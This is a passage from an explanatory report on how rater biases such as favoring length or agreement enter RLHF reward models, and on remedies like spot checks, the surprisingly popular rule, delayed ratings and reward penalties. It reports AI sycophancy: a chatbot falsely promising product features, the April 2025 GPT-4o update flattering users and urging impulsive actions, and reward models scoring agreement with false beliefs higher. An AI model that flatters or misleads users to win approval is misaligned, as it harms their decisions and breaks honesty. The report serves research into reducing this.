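Raters can earn even more than that by judging on length, because everyone sees the same lengths. Suppose all raters in Chen, Feng and Yu's scheme report that the longer answer is better. Rater i then earns 2 if Z's length falls between those of X and Y, and 0 otherwise. If the lengths are in random order, raters average about 0.67. Raters who study the answers and have a 73% chance of picking the better one in each pair would average only about 0.14. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Carrot and Stick*, because the theorem assumes that raters have no second signal, such as length, to use.

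The impossibility result limits what a scheme can guarantee, but it doesn't predict what raters will do. Careful honesty can still be an equilibrium, and in some situations it pays the most. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues object that the experiment with collusion was a repeated game and involved no task that took real effort. Raters who never meet may struggle to agree on an arbitrary code, but they can settle on "longer is better" without meeting, since many already lean that way.

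### Paying for agreement with trusted checks

Gao and colleagues propose an alternative that ignores other raters' reports. With probability p, the developer obtains a trusted label for a pair and pays the rater according to whether the two labels match. Otherwise the rater gets a flat amount. Coordinating with other raters now gains nothing. Careful work is the best choice, whatever others do, when

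p > cost of effort / (average bonus for careful work − average bonus for the shortcut)

Raters can earn the bonus only on pairs the developer checks against a trusted label. Suppose the bonus is $1 and careful work takes effort the rater values at 5 cents per pair. If careful raters match the trusted label 80% of the time and picking the longer answer matches it 50% of the time, the developer has to check about 17% of pairs to make careful work worthwhile. If longer answers are correct more often, so that picking them matches 70% of the time, it has to check 50%. The developer could check fewer pairs by choosing ones in which the shorter answer is right as often as the longer one.

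Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding peer prediction on the unchecked pairs takes at least as many checks as using spot checks alone. The proof covers every scheme they knew of in the class they study. Payments for agreement also reward raters who use the shortcut together, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. They also report that a peer-grading system based on spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

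Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute how general this is. Gao and colleagues let raters choose only between full effort and none, and try to minimize the number of checks. *Spot Check Equivalence* cites simulations in which raters could choose any level of effort. When the other raters worked reasonably hard, peer prediction was about as sensitive to a rater's effort as checking 20% of tasks against the truth. Peer prediction could therefore save a lot of money where expert labels are expensive. However, the model in *Spot Check Equivalence* assumes that raters report honestly and that their errors are independent once their effort and the right answer are fixed, which rules out a shared bias.

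Spot checks also depend on the quality of the trusted labels, which Gao and colleagues assume are unbiased but possibly noisy. If the expert who checks the coin pair also finds B convincing, raters earn the bonus for the wrong answer.

### Errors that effort would remove

A bonus for matching the correct label gives raters a reason to look harder, but whether that helps depends on why they chose the wrong one. Suppose A is correct, 40% of raters skim and always pick B, and the other 60% read carefully and pick A 58% of the time. A gets about 35% of all votes. If the skimmers start reading as carefully as the rest to earn the bonus, A's share rises to 58% and the majority becomes correct. But the votes could split the same way if all the raters were already reading carefully, and then the bonus would change nothing.

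Both kinds of error probably occur with AI answers. *Spot Check Equivalence* warns that without proper incentives, raters may not make the effort to tell a truthful answer from one that only sounds authoritative. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment earned more for correct judgments and used all the time they had, but they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from the trained models.

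More effort can even increase the majority for a wrong answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a bonus for raters who do well on questions with known answers. In one version of their model, a rater is attentive with probability θ and otherwise clicks at random. An attentive rater's labels follow what they treat as the ideal preference. Suppose instead that attentive raters have the shared bias and choose the right answer, A, only 35% of the time. When θ is one half, random clicks raise A's share to 42.5%. If the bonus succeeds and θ rises to 1, A's share falls to 35%.

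Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have very certain answers and look like ordinary questions, so that raters can't recognize them. In their experiment on the survey platform Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behavior better than standard attention checks. But a rater who overvalues length can still reject an absurd answer, so passing these questions mainly shows that the rater was attentive. Liu and colleagues also use a reward model to help select the questions, and if that model has learned to favor length, its confidence in an answer could reflect length rather than quality. To detect a bias toward length, a developer would need questions on which a short answer is clearly right and a long, polished one is clearly wrong.

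Adding more golden questions also reduces the developer's losses slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss from not directly observing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the loss only about 14-fold.

A bonus gives a rater who sincerely believes in the law of averages no reason to report A, because that rater expects the answer key to list B. Feedback after each check might change the rater's mind, but the change would come from the explanation, which the developer could provide without a bonus.

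### An experiment in which payment reduced a bias

Faltings and colleagues showed that pay can correct some shared biases. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, to count the cameras, phones and similar devices visible in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers read that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image, and their counts shifted toward that number.

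The most successful scheme, called Peer Truth Serum, pays for matching another worker but pays less when the matching answer is a common one:

bonus for matching on answer x = c / R(x)

Here c is a constant and R(x) is how often the developer expects workers to give answer x. In the experiment, Faltings and colleagues simplified the formula to 1 cent for a match near the number in the hint and 6 cents for any other match. The ordinary agreement bonus was 4 cents. The table gives the error in the average count.

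| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the misleading hint, Peer Truth Serum reduced the error by about 85% compared with a flat fee (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the ordinary agreement bonus was less certain (p = 0.06), and all the workers counted devices in the same photograph. Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks workers to predict other people's answers, did badly, apparently because it confused them. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%.

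The bias in this experiment was easier to correct than raters' preference for length, for two reasons. Raters could get close to 34 by counting carefully, so effort would remove most of the error. Faltings and colleagues had also introduced the bias themselves, so they knew which answers to pay less for. They acknowledge that the scheme requires knowing the likely bias, and suggest estimating it from answers to similar tasks.

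On the coin pair, the same formula can preserve the minority's correct votes, which plain agreement pay would lose. Suppose c is 10 cents and R(B) is 75%, with the same expectations as before. Raters who prefer A expect 12 cents for reporting A and 9.3 for reporting B. Those who prefer B expect 10.7 cents for reporting B and 8 for reporting A. Both groups therefore do best by reporting honestly. This works for any R(B) between 70% and 80%. If the developer used the actual vote share of 65%, raters who prefer A would again switch to B. Even with R(B) set correctly, the honest vote still favors the wrong answer, 65 to 35.

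### The surprisingly popular answer

Raters' expectations about how others will answer contain information that their votes lack. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

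Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. Yes gets fewer votes than people predicted on average, so the rule selects no. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, since both groups were about equally confident.

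On the coin pair, 65% of raters choose B and predict 80% for B, while 35% choose A and predict 70% for B. The average prediction is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%

B gets only 65% of the votes. A gets 35% when people expected 23.5%, so the rule picks A, the correct answer.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for a large group of ideal respondents, provided that not everyone votes for the correct answer. These respondents don't know which answer is right, but they know how people would vote if either answer were right. On the coin pair, they would know that B, the long, confident answer, gets 93% of the votes when it is better by 1 point and 65% when it is worse by 1 point. Since they are unsure which is true, their predictions fall between the two percentages. If B is wrong, its actual share of 65% is therefore lower than the average prediction.

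The rule can therefore overcome a shared bias if the truth still affects how raters vote. If 65% of raters would choose the longer answer whether or not it was correct, ideal respondents would all predict 65%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

For the rule to work, real raters who choose A also have to realize that many others will wrongly choose B. If those who choose B predict that 80% of raters will choose it, those who choose A have to predict more than about 37%. If they predicted only 30%, the average prediction would be 62.5%, below the actual 65%, and the rule would pick B. If those who choose B correctly predicted 65%, those who choose A would have to predict more than 65%. Someone who spots the fallacy in B probably knows how common it is, but someone who finds a subtle error in a polished medical answer may not realize that others missed it.

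Predictions can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the long answer is correct and gets 93% of the votes, but raters overestimate how much other people like length and predict 95%. The rule would then overturn a correct verdict.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers. In that study, the average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

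An experiment on art prices is closer to the problem of length. Art professionals and graduate students judged whether works had sold for more than $30,000. Expensive works are rare, so raters who are unsure are sensible to guess low. But when everyone does this, the vote counts the same background knowledge many times. For a $100,000 work, the average professional was right 30% of the time, and the professionals' majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to judge a work expensive. If raters choose long answers because long answers are usually better, their votes repeat shared knowledge in the same way.

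A rater who wanted A to win could cheat by predicting very few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards accurate predictions and also pays for each answer according to the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. On the coin pair, the payment for the answer would be about +0.42 for A and −0.16 for B. The confusion among Faltings and colleagues' workers suggests that this scheme would be hard to explain to hired raters.

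Researchers have recently applied the idea to AI training, with models in place of human respondents. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed for one answer. With each answer, the model also predicted what its other answers would be, and Bayesian Truth Serum scores were the training reward. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

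Mytsyk and colleagues treat sycophancy as a gap between a model's output and the answer supported by what it has learned, which makes it more like a misreport than a sincere error. Their reward is designed to bring out that answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model had learned that heads is due, the goal would be to make it give that answer consistently. They also cite a 2026 warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

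No one seems to have published a test of the surprisingly popular rule on human comparisons of AI answers. A test would require several raters for each pair and an answer key to check the verdicts. The extra question may take raters little time. In Prelec and colleagues' general knowledge study, people took an average of 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence level and a prediction, which is less time than it takes to read two long answers.

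## Changing how the ratings are collected

Payment can change what raters report, but it doesn't correct a rater who honestly believes that heads is due. A developer can instead change what the rater sees or knows before choosing. Suppose every rater of the coin pair first reads a note explaining that the tosses are independent, which makes A seem 1 point better. A's share of the votes then rises from σ(−0.62), or 35%, to σ(0.38), or 59%. If the note instead defended the law of averages and made A seem 1 point worse, A's share would fall from 35% to 17%. With enough raters, the majority on this pair would choose the answer the note favors, whether or not the note was correct.

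Presenting answers as audio instead of text can also change the ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them. But listeners can't glance back at the first answer, and in 23% of trials they chose to replay it. Good agreement also required about nine listeners per pair, which costs nine times as much as a single label.

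### More time and more expertise

Giving raters more time, like paying them a bonus for effort, helps only those who would find the mistake if they looked longer. Careful rating is also slow. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), judging one critique of a short argument against a full rubric took about 5 to 15 minutes, which would cost $1.25 to $3.75 at $15 an hour. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid 416 people about $15 an hour and collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. In some conditions, AI help made raters take much longer, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve. Because the extra time came with AI help, this doesn't show the effect of time alone.

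General experience isn't enough either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors reviewed AI-written code. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet they caught fewer deliberately planted bugs than AI models did. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame short reviews, then gaps in specialized knowledge, such as how a particular software library works. An expert therefore has to know the subject of the answer, and few people know the subject of every prompt in a large dataset.

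Experts may also use length as a guide to quality. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators picked the better answer more often than chance, and about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. But the better answers were usually longer, so annotators may have been responding to substance.

### Answer keys and sources

A rater with an answer key can check an answer instead of relying on how convincing it seems. In McAleese and colleagues' project, contractors planted bugs in AI-written code and described each one. Raters who saw these descriptions while comparing critiques of the code agreed with one another more than raters who did not. Critique-writing models trained without the planted bugs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement was the cause. However, the descriptions cover only known bugs, and planted bugs differ from the mistakes that models make on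 their own.

Where no answer key exists, the developer can give raters sources. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

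Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than unassisted raters when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were 84 to 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing sets of arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because they ignored them.

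Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and using the majority vote of people given quotations for the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 80.6% for an unassisted majority. However, the "correct" labels came from other human raters, so an error that both groups made would be scored as correct.

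### Critiques written by a model

A critique points to specific faults, so it can help a rater who wouldn't know what to look up. McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques and ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

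The critique may have helped raters notice problems, but CriticGPT also selected the answers they reviewed, and those may have been worse to begin with. The 24% figure also reflects raters' verdicts rather than confirmed errors. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and longer critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases while removing old ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse.

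Shi and colleagues found that when a model helped raters, they made more of the same mistakes as the model. Some raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. For others, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and suggested answers where its confidence was high. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer was used as the group's answer. The table shows how often the group's answer was correct, first without help and then with it.

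| Type of help | When the model alone was right | When the model alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that raters were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, and the model's own answer didn't always match the advice raters saw.

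In one case, a trading program told its manager about an insider tip and said it had considered the tip without acting on it directly. Three unassisted raters correctly judged that the message wasn't deceptive. Three others, who saw a suggestion that the program was trying to obscure its reasons, all called the message deceptive. They were less confident than the unassisted raters, but a dataset that stored only their choices would contain three matching labels and no record of their lower confidence.

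In another case, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The first reply discussed the concern, and the second opened by calling it "completely valid". All three unassisted raters chose the first reply, as the user had. Gemini's smaller questions were about which reply gave more empathetic and detailed validation, and all three raters who saw them chose the second. The help created a bias toward agreeing with the user that the unassisted raters didn't show. Shi and colleagues picked both cases because the help changed so many answers, so the cases show how this can happen but not how often.

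Giving raters the same critique can also make them look more reliable. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This was a single paper, but it illustrates why agreement among raters who read the same critique is weak evidence that they are right. Asking raters for a first choice before showing them the critique would at least preserve their independent views, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing this.

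### Ratings after the consequences are known

Some advice seems good until the user acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot for shoppers who couldn't see the products' specifications. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased if the chatbot falsely promises it, but disappointed when the television arrives.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The two chatbots were then tried by 200 people, who rated them both before and after learning the outcome:

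| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True benefit is −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest available price. The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, even though one was much more useful.

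Customers who rate a chatbot immediately base the rating on what they expect to happen, and the chatbot can inflate that expectation. If they rate it later, they can judge what did happen. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes also work, even if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as it ignores what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

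Later ratings helped less with reducing sycophancy. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on later ratings 0.667.

Outcomes can also mislead raters by chance. If a user reads answer B and bets on heads, the coin will land heads half the time and make B look right. Raters would need to see the results of many such bets. To see how a business plan turns out, the developer would have to wait a year or trust a simulation of a much more complicated future.

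### Training raters to apply a standard

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people which standard to use when comparing routes in a simple driving game. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One standard favored the route that had earned more points so far, and another favored the route with better decisions.

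After training, people's choices closely followed the standard they had learned. In a follow-up experiment, people had to apply their training in a new setting, and for one of the standards their choices no longer followed what they had learned, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped with some standards in some settings. Similar training might teach raters of AI answers to put correctness before polish, but it can't help a rater who doesn't know that the tosses are independent. Raters trained on probability questions might also go back to favoring polish on medical ones.

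Practice may also help. The accuracy of Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, although weaker raters may have dropped out. By the last round, showing raters quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered the odds of a correct rating by about a quarter. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether assistance still helps as raters gain experience.

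Written guidelines can produce consistent ratings. In *Play Favorites*, trained annotators matched a more experienced team 91% of the time on average. But both teams followed the same guidelines, so this comparison wouldn't detect a mistake in the guidelines.

Instructions can shift ratings in ways a developer doesn't intend. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences about its behavior. For example, a short road beside a cliff is a good choice only if the driver is skilled. Telling raters that a chatbot is an expert might similarly make them more willing to accept its confident mistakes.

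### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that ratings are more biased toward agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, a setup they call author-coupled labeling. Someone who asks "Heads must be due by now, right?" probably believes it, while an independent rater may not.

Raters' bias toward agreement is measured on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the chance that raters pick the agreeing answer, the bias is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs. When this average is positive, a reward model that fits the votes exactly will give agreeing answers higher scores on average. Counting which answer wins more often isn't enough, because the average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most pairs. For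 example, if it gets 55% of the votes on nine pairs and 5% on a tenth, the average is −0.11.

Independent raters would reduce only the bias that comes from raters' own beliefs, and only if most of them don't share the user's misconception.

To test the conjecture, a developer could collect prompts that state a false belief, write an agreeing and a correcting answer to each, and have both the prompt's author and a stranger choose between them. Adding a third group of strangers who share the belief would show whether writing the prompt has an effect beyond holding the belief. If authors chose the agreeing answer 65% of the time and strangers 55%, about 375 choices from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could then train a model on each set of ratings, since the conjecture also predicts that the model trained on the authors' ratings will be more sycophantic.

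Shapira and colleagues did not run such a test, and the evidence from other studies is indirect. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues usually overrated critiques they had written themselves, but writing a critique is different from writing the prompt. PRISM participants rated answers to their own prompts, but the measure of agreement described earlier was too crude to settle the question.

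Shi and colleagues' data suggest a drawback to using independent raters. On pairs of replies that the original user had also judged, unassisted raters matched the user's choice only 46% of the time. They hadn't seen the earlier conversation, so they may not have known what the user wanted, and the mismatch is weak evidence of bias.

### Replacing people with AI raters

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to human preferences, and they see this as support for AI feedback. But AI raters have biases too, and these don't always match people's.

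Reward models differ in whether they favor or penalize long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on math answers that varied in length but not in correctness. An older model favored long answers, while newer ones could overcorrect and penalize them.

Reward models also sometimes favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

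The evidence on confidence is more limited. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model against a public reward model, the language model's confidence rose only after they added a length penalty, so the reward model doesn't seem to have strongly rewarded confidence by itself. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers were easier to mislead, giving higher ratings as the chatbot's advice got worse.

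These experiments don't show whether people or AI raters have larger biases, because none of them had both judge the same answers before and after an edit. Reward models may also have learned some of their preferences from human ratings.

AI models also tend to make the same errors, as the panels of judges described earlier did. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between which questions Sonnet and Gemini answered correctly was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Always picking whichever source was right would give 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 78 to 79% with people and one model. People were therefore more useful than a second model, even though they were slightly less accurate than either model.

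In practice, it is hard to know which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, raters and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Jain and colleagues did better on fact-checking, where the AI's confidence closely tracked its accuracy. Confidence doesn't help when a model repeats the same mistake. On unsafe tasks for a household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, and the selection rule chose Sonnet's answer.

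### Choosing a remedy

The earlier tests can narrow the choice, since each remedy addresses a different cause of error.

| What the tests found | What to try first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves and errors fall evenly | More raters, with the same procedure | Higher cost |
| Errors fall when raters work longer or earn a bonus for accuracy | More time, with spot checks | Some raters were already careful |
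| Raters stand by false claims | An answer key, or quotations from sources | The sources are wrong or selective |
| Raters miss faults that a specialist would see | Experts in that subject, or critiques shown after a first choice | Everyone accepts the same mistaken critique |
| Padding wins votes | Training on pairs where the short answer is right | Raters start to penalize length, or revert on new topics |
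| Votes follow the user's stated opinion | Hiding the opinion, if the question makes sense without it | Raters lose useful context |
| Votes follow the raters' own opinions | Independent raters with varied views | Most people share the misconception |
| Ratings fall once users see the results | Rating after the outcome | Luck decides the outcome |

The developer should run a small trial on gold-labeled pairs before a full collection. They can randomly assign half the raters to the new procedure, then count the errors it fixes and the correct choices it turns into errors. The trial can also include an AI rater, for which the most useful figure is its accuracy on the pairs that people get wrong.

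Errors should be counted separately for pairs where the longer answer is correct and pairs where the shorter one is. In the earlier sample of 200 pairs, raters made 10 errors when the longer answer was right and 40 when the shorter one was. An instruction to favor brevity could overshoot and swap those numbers. The total would still be 50, so overall accuracy would be the same even though the bias had reversed.

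## Subtracting a known bias from the reward

A developer who knows what raters overvalue can subtract that bias from the reward before training the language model. This is useful because better collection doesn't repair ratings the developer already has, and it seldom removes a bias completely. Subtraction can be worthwhile even for a modest bias, since reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a large change in behavior.

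### How training amplifies a modest bias

Suppose that on questions like the coin one, 20% of a language model's answers are confident and wrong, and the rest are right. A reward model that has learned from the 65–35 vote scores the wrong answers 0.62 points higher. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The strength of optimization, β, measures how much the reward counts relative to that penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new share of wrong answers is

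0.2 × e^(0.62β) / (0.2 × e^(0.62β) + 0.8)

This gives 32% at strength 1, 62% at strength 3 and 99% at strength 10. Even an advantage of 0.1, which corresponds to only 52.5% of the votes, would double the share to 40% at strength 10.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a behavior occurs equals its covariance with e^(β × reward) among the starting model's answers, divided by the average of e^(β × reward). Under weak optimization, only average rewards matter, so agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

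Under stronger optimization, a few very high scores can determine whether agreement becomes more or less common. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreeing answers score much higher on average, and they become more common at optimization strength 1. At strength 2, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh them, and agreement becomes less common. Similarly, a reward model that favors corrections on average may still increase agreement if a few agreeing answers score very high.

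Shapira and colleagues add that amplification nearly vanishes if the starting model almost never makes the mistake, but this is true only while optimization is fairly weak. If 1% of answers were wrong at the start, 1.8% would be wrong at optimization strength 1 and 83% at strength 10.

The reward gap can be traced to the raters through the statistic described earlier, the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. If the reward model fits the votes exactly, this average equals the gap. When 65% of raters pick the agreeing answer, it is ln(65/35), or 0.62. For an imperfect fit, Shapira and colleagues prove that

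reward gap ≥ rater bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted vote shares, and all actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is 2 percentage points and the shares lie between 10% and 90%, a rater bias of 0.62 guarantees a gap of at least 0.40.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, and agreement outscored correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The prompts were mostly quiz questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given, and agreement scored higher slightly more often. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with about 0.4 billion. However, they generated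 the agreeing and correcting answers with different instructions and didn't control for length or tone, so agreeing answers may have scored higher partly because their style was more encouraging.

These gaps predicted whether agreement would rise or fall under best-of-N, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The shift grew with N. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. In the example with 20% wrong answers, if every wrong answer scored even slightly higher than every right one, the top-scoring answer would be wrong 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% of the time with N = 16.

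### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company also blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

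The theorem explains how reweighting the signals could have this effect even if users' tastes stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal scores answers that correct the user 1 point higher than answers that agree, while user feedback scores the agreeing answers 1.5 points higher. If feedback has 20% of the weight, correcting the user leads by 0.5 points overall, and weak optimization reduces agreement. If it has 50%, agreeing leads by 0.25 points, and the same optimization increases agreement. The direction changes at 40%. These weights are invented because OpenAI didn't publish the real ones.

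OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial measured user approval, which the new signal also rewarded, so a bias toward agreement would have raised both the trial results and the reward. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

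This account is consistent with the amplification mechanism but doesn't separate its effect from those of other changes. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The raters had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement makes the bias worse.

### Four ways to remove a known bias

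LMSYS corrected its leaderboard for length by adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula and ranking models by the remaining score. A developer can correct a reward model the same way, by fitting a quality score and a length term together and then training the language model on the quality score alone. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a reward model that has already been trained. It estimates the average reward at each length with locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve by relying mostly on answers of similar length, and subtracts that average from each score. This raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

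The developer has to name the feature in advance and assume that true quality doesn't vary with it. If long answers score 0.6 points higher but 0.2 of that reflects better quality, subtracting the full 0.6 leaves them 0.2 points too low. Gold labels can give a better estimate of the bias. In the earlier sample of 200 pairs, the estimated length bias was 0.90 after accounting for the longer answers that deserved to win.

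Other reward models have separate outputs for length and quality. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, train both outputs on the same votes, with an extra penalty in the loss:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

Minimizing this pushes the first correlation toward 0 and the second toward 1. In ODIN, an earlier method of this type, the developer then discards the length output and uses only the quality output for reinforcement learning. This again assumes that better answers aren't longer on average. A developer could build a similar output for confidence or flattery, but would need a way to measure them as reliably as a program measures length by counting words.

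The developer can also change the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate extra pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity. This requires changing an answer's length without changing its content, which is also the difficulty in the edit test.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λA

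λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

A is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 otherwise. m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers to the prompt that agree with the belief, and m₀ is the same average over those that correct it. Suppose the confidently wrong answers in the coin example agree with a user who thinks heads is due. They all score 0.62 more than the right ones, so m₁ / m₀ is e^(0.62β), which makes λ 0.62 and returns the share of wrong answers to 20%. If scores varied within each group, λ would generally depend on β, and the developer would have to recalculate it after changing the strength of training.

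Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest effective correction. Among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. But this correction only stops training from making the problem worse. In the coin example, subtracting the whole bias of 1.62 would give the right answers their true 1-point advantage, and training at strength 1 would then reduce the wrong share from 20% to 8%.

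Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

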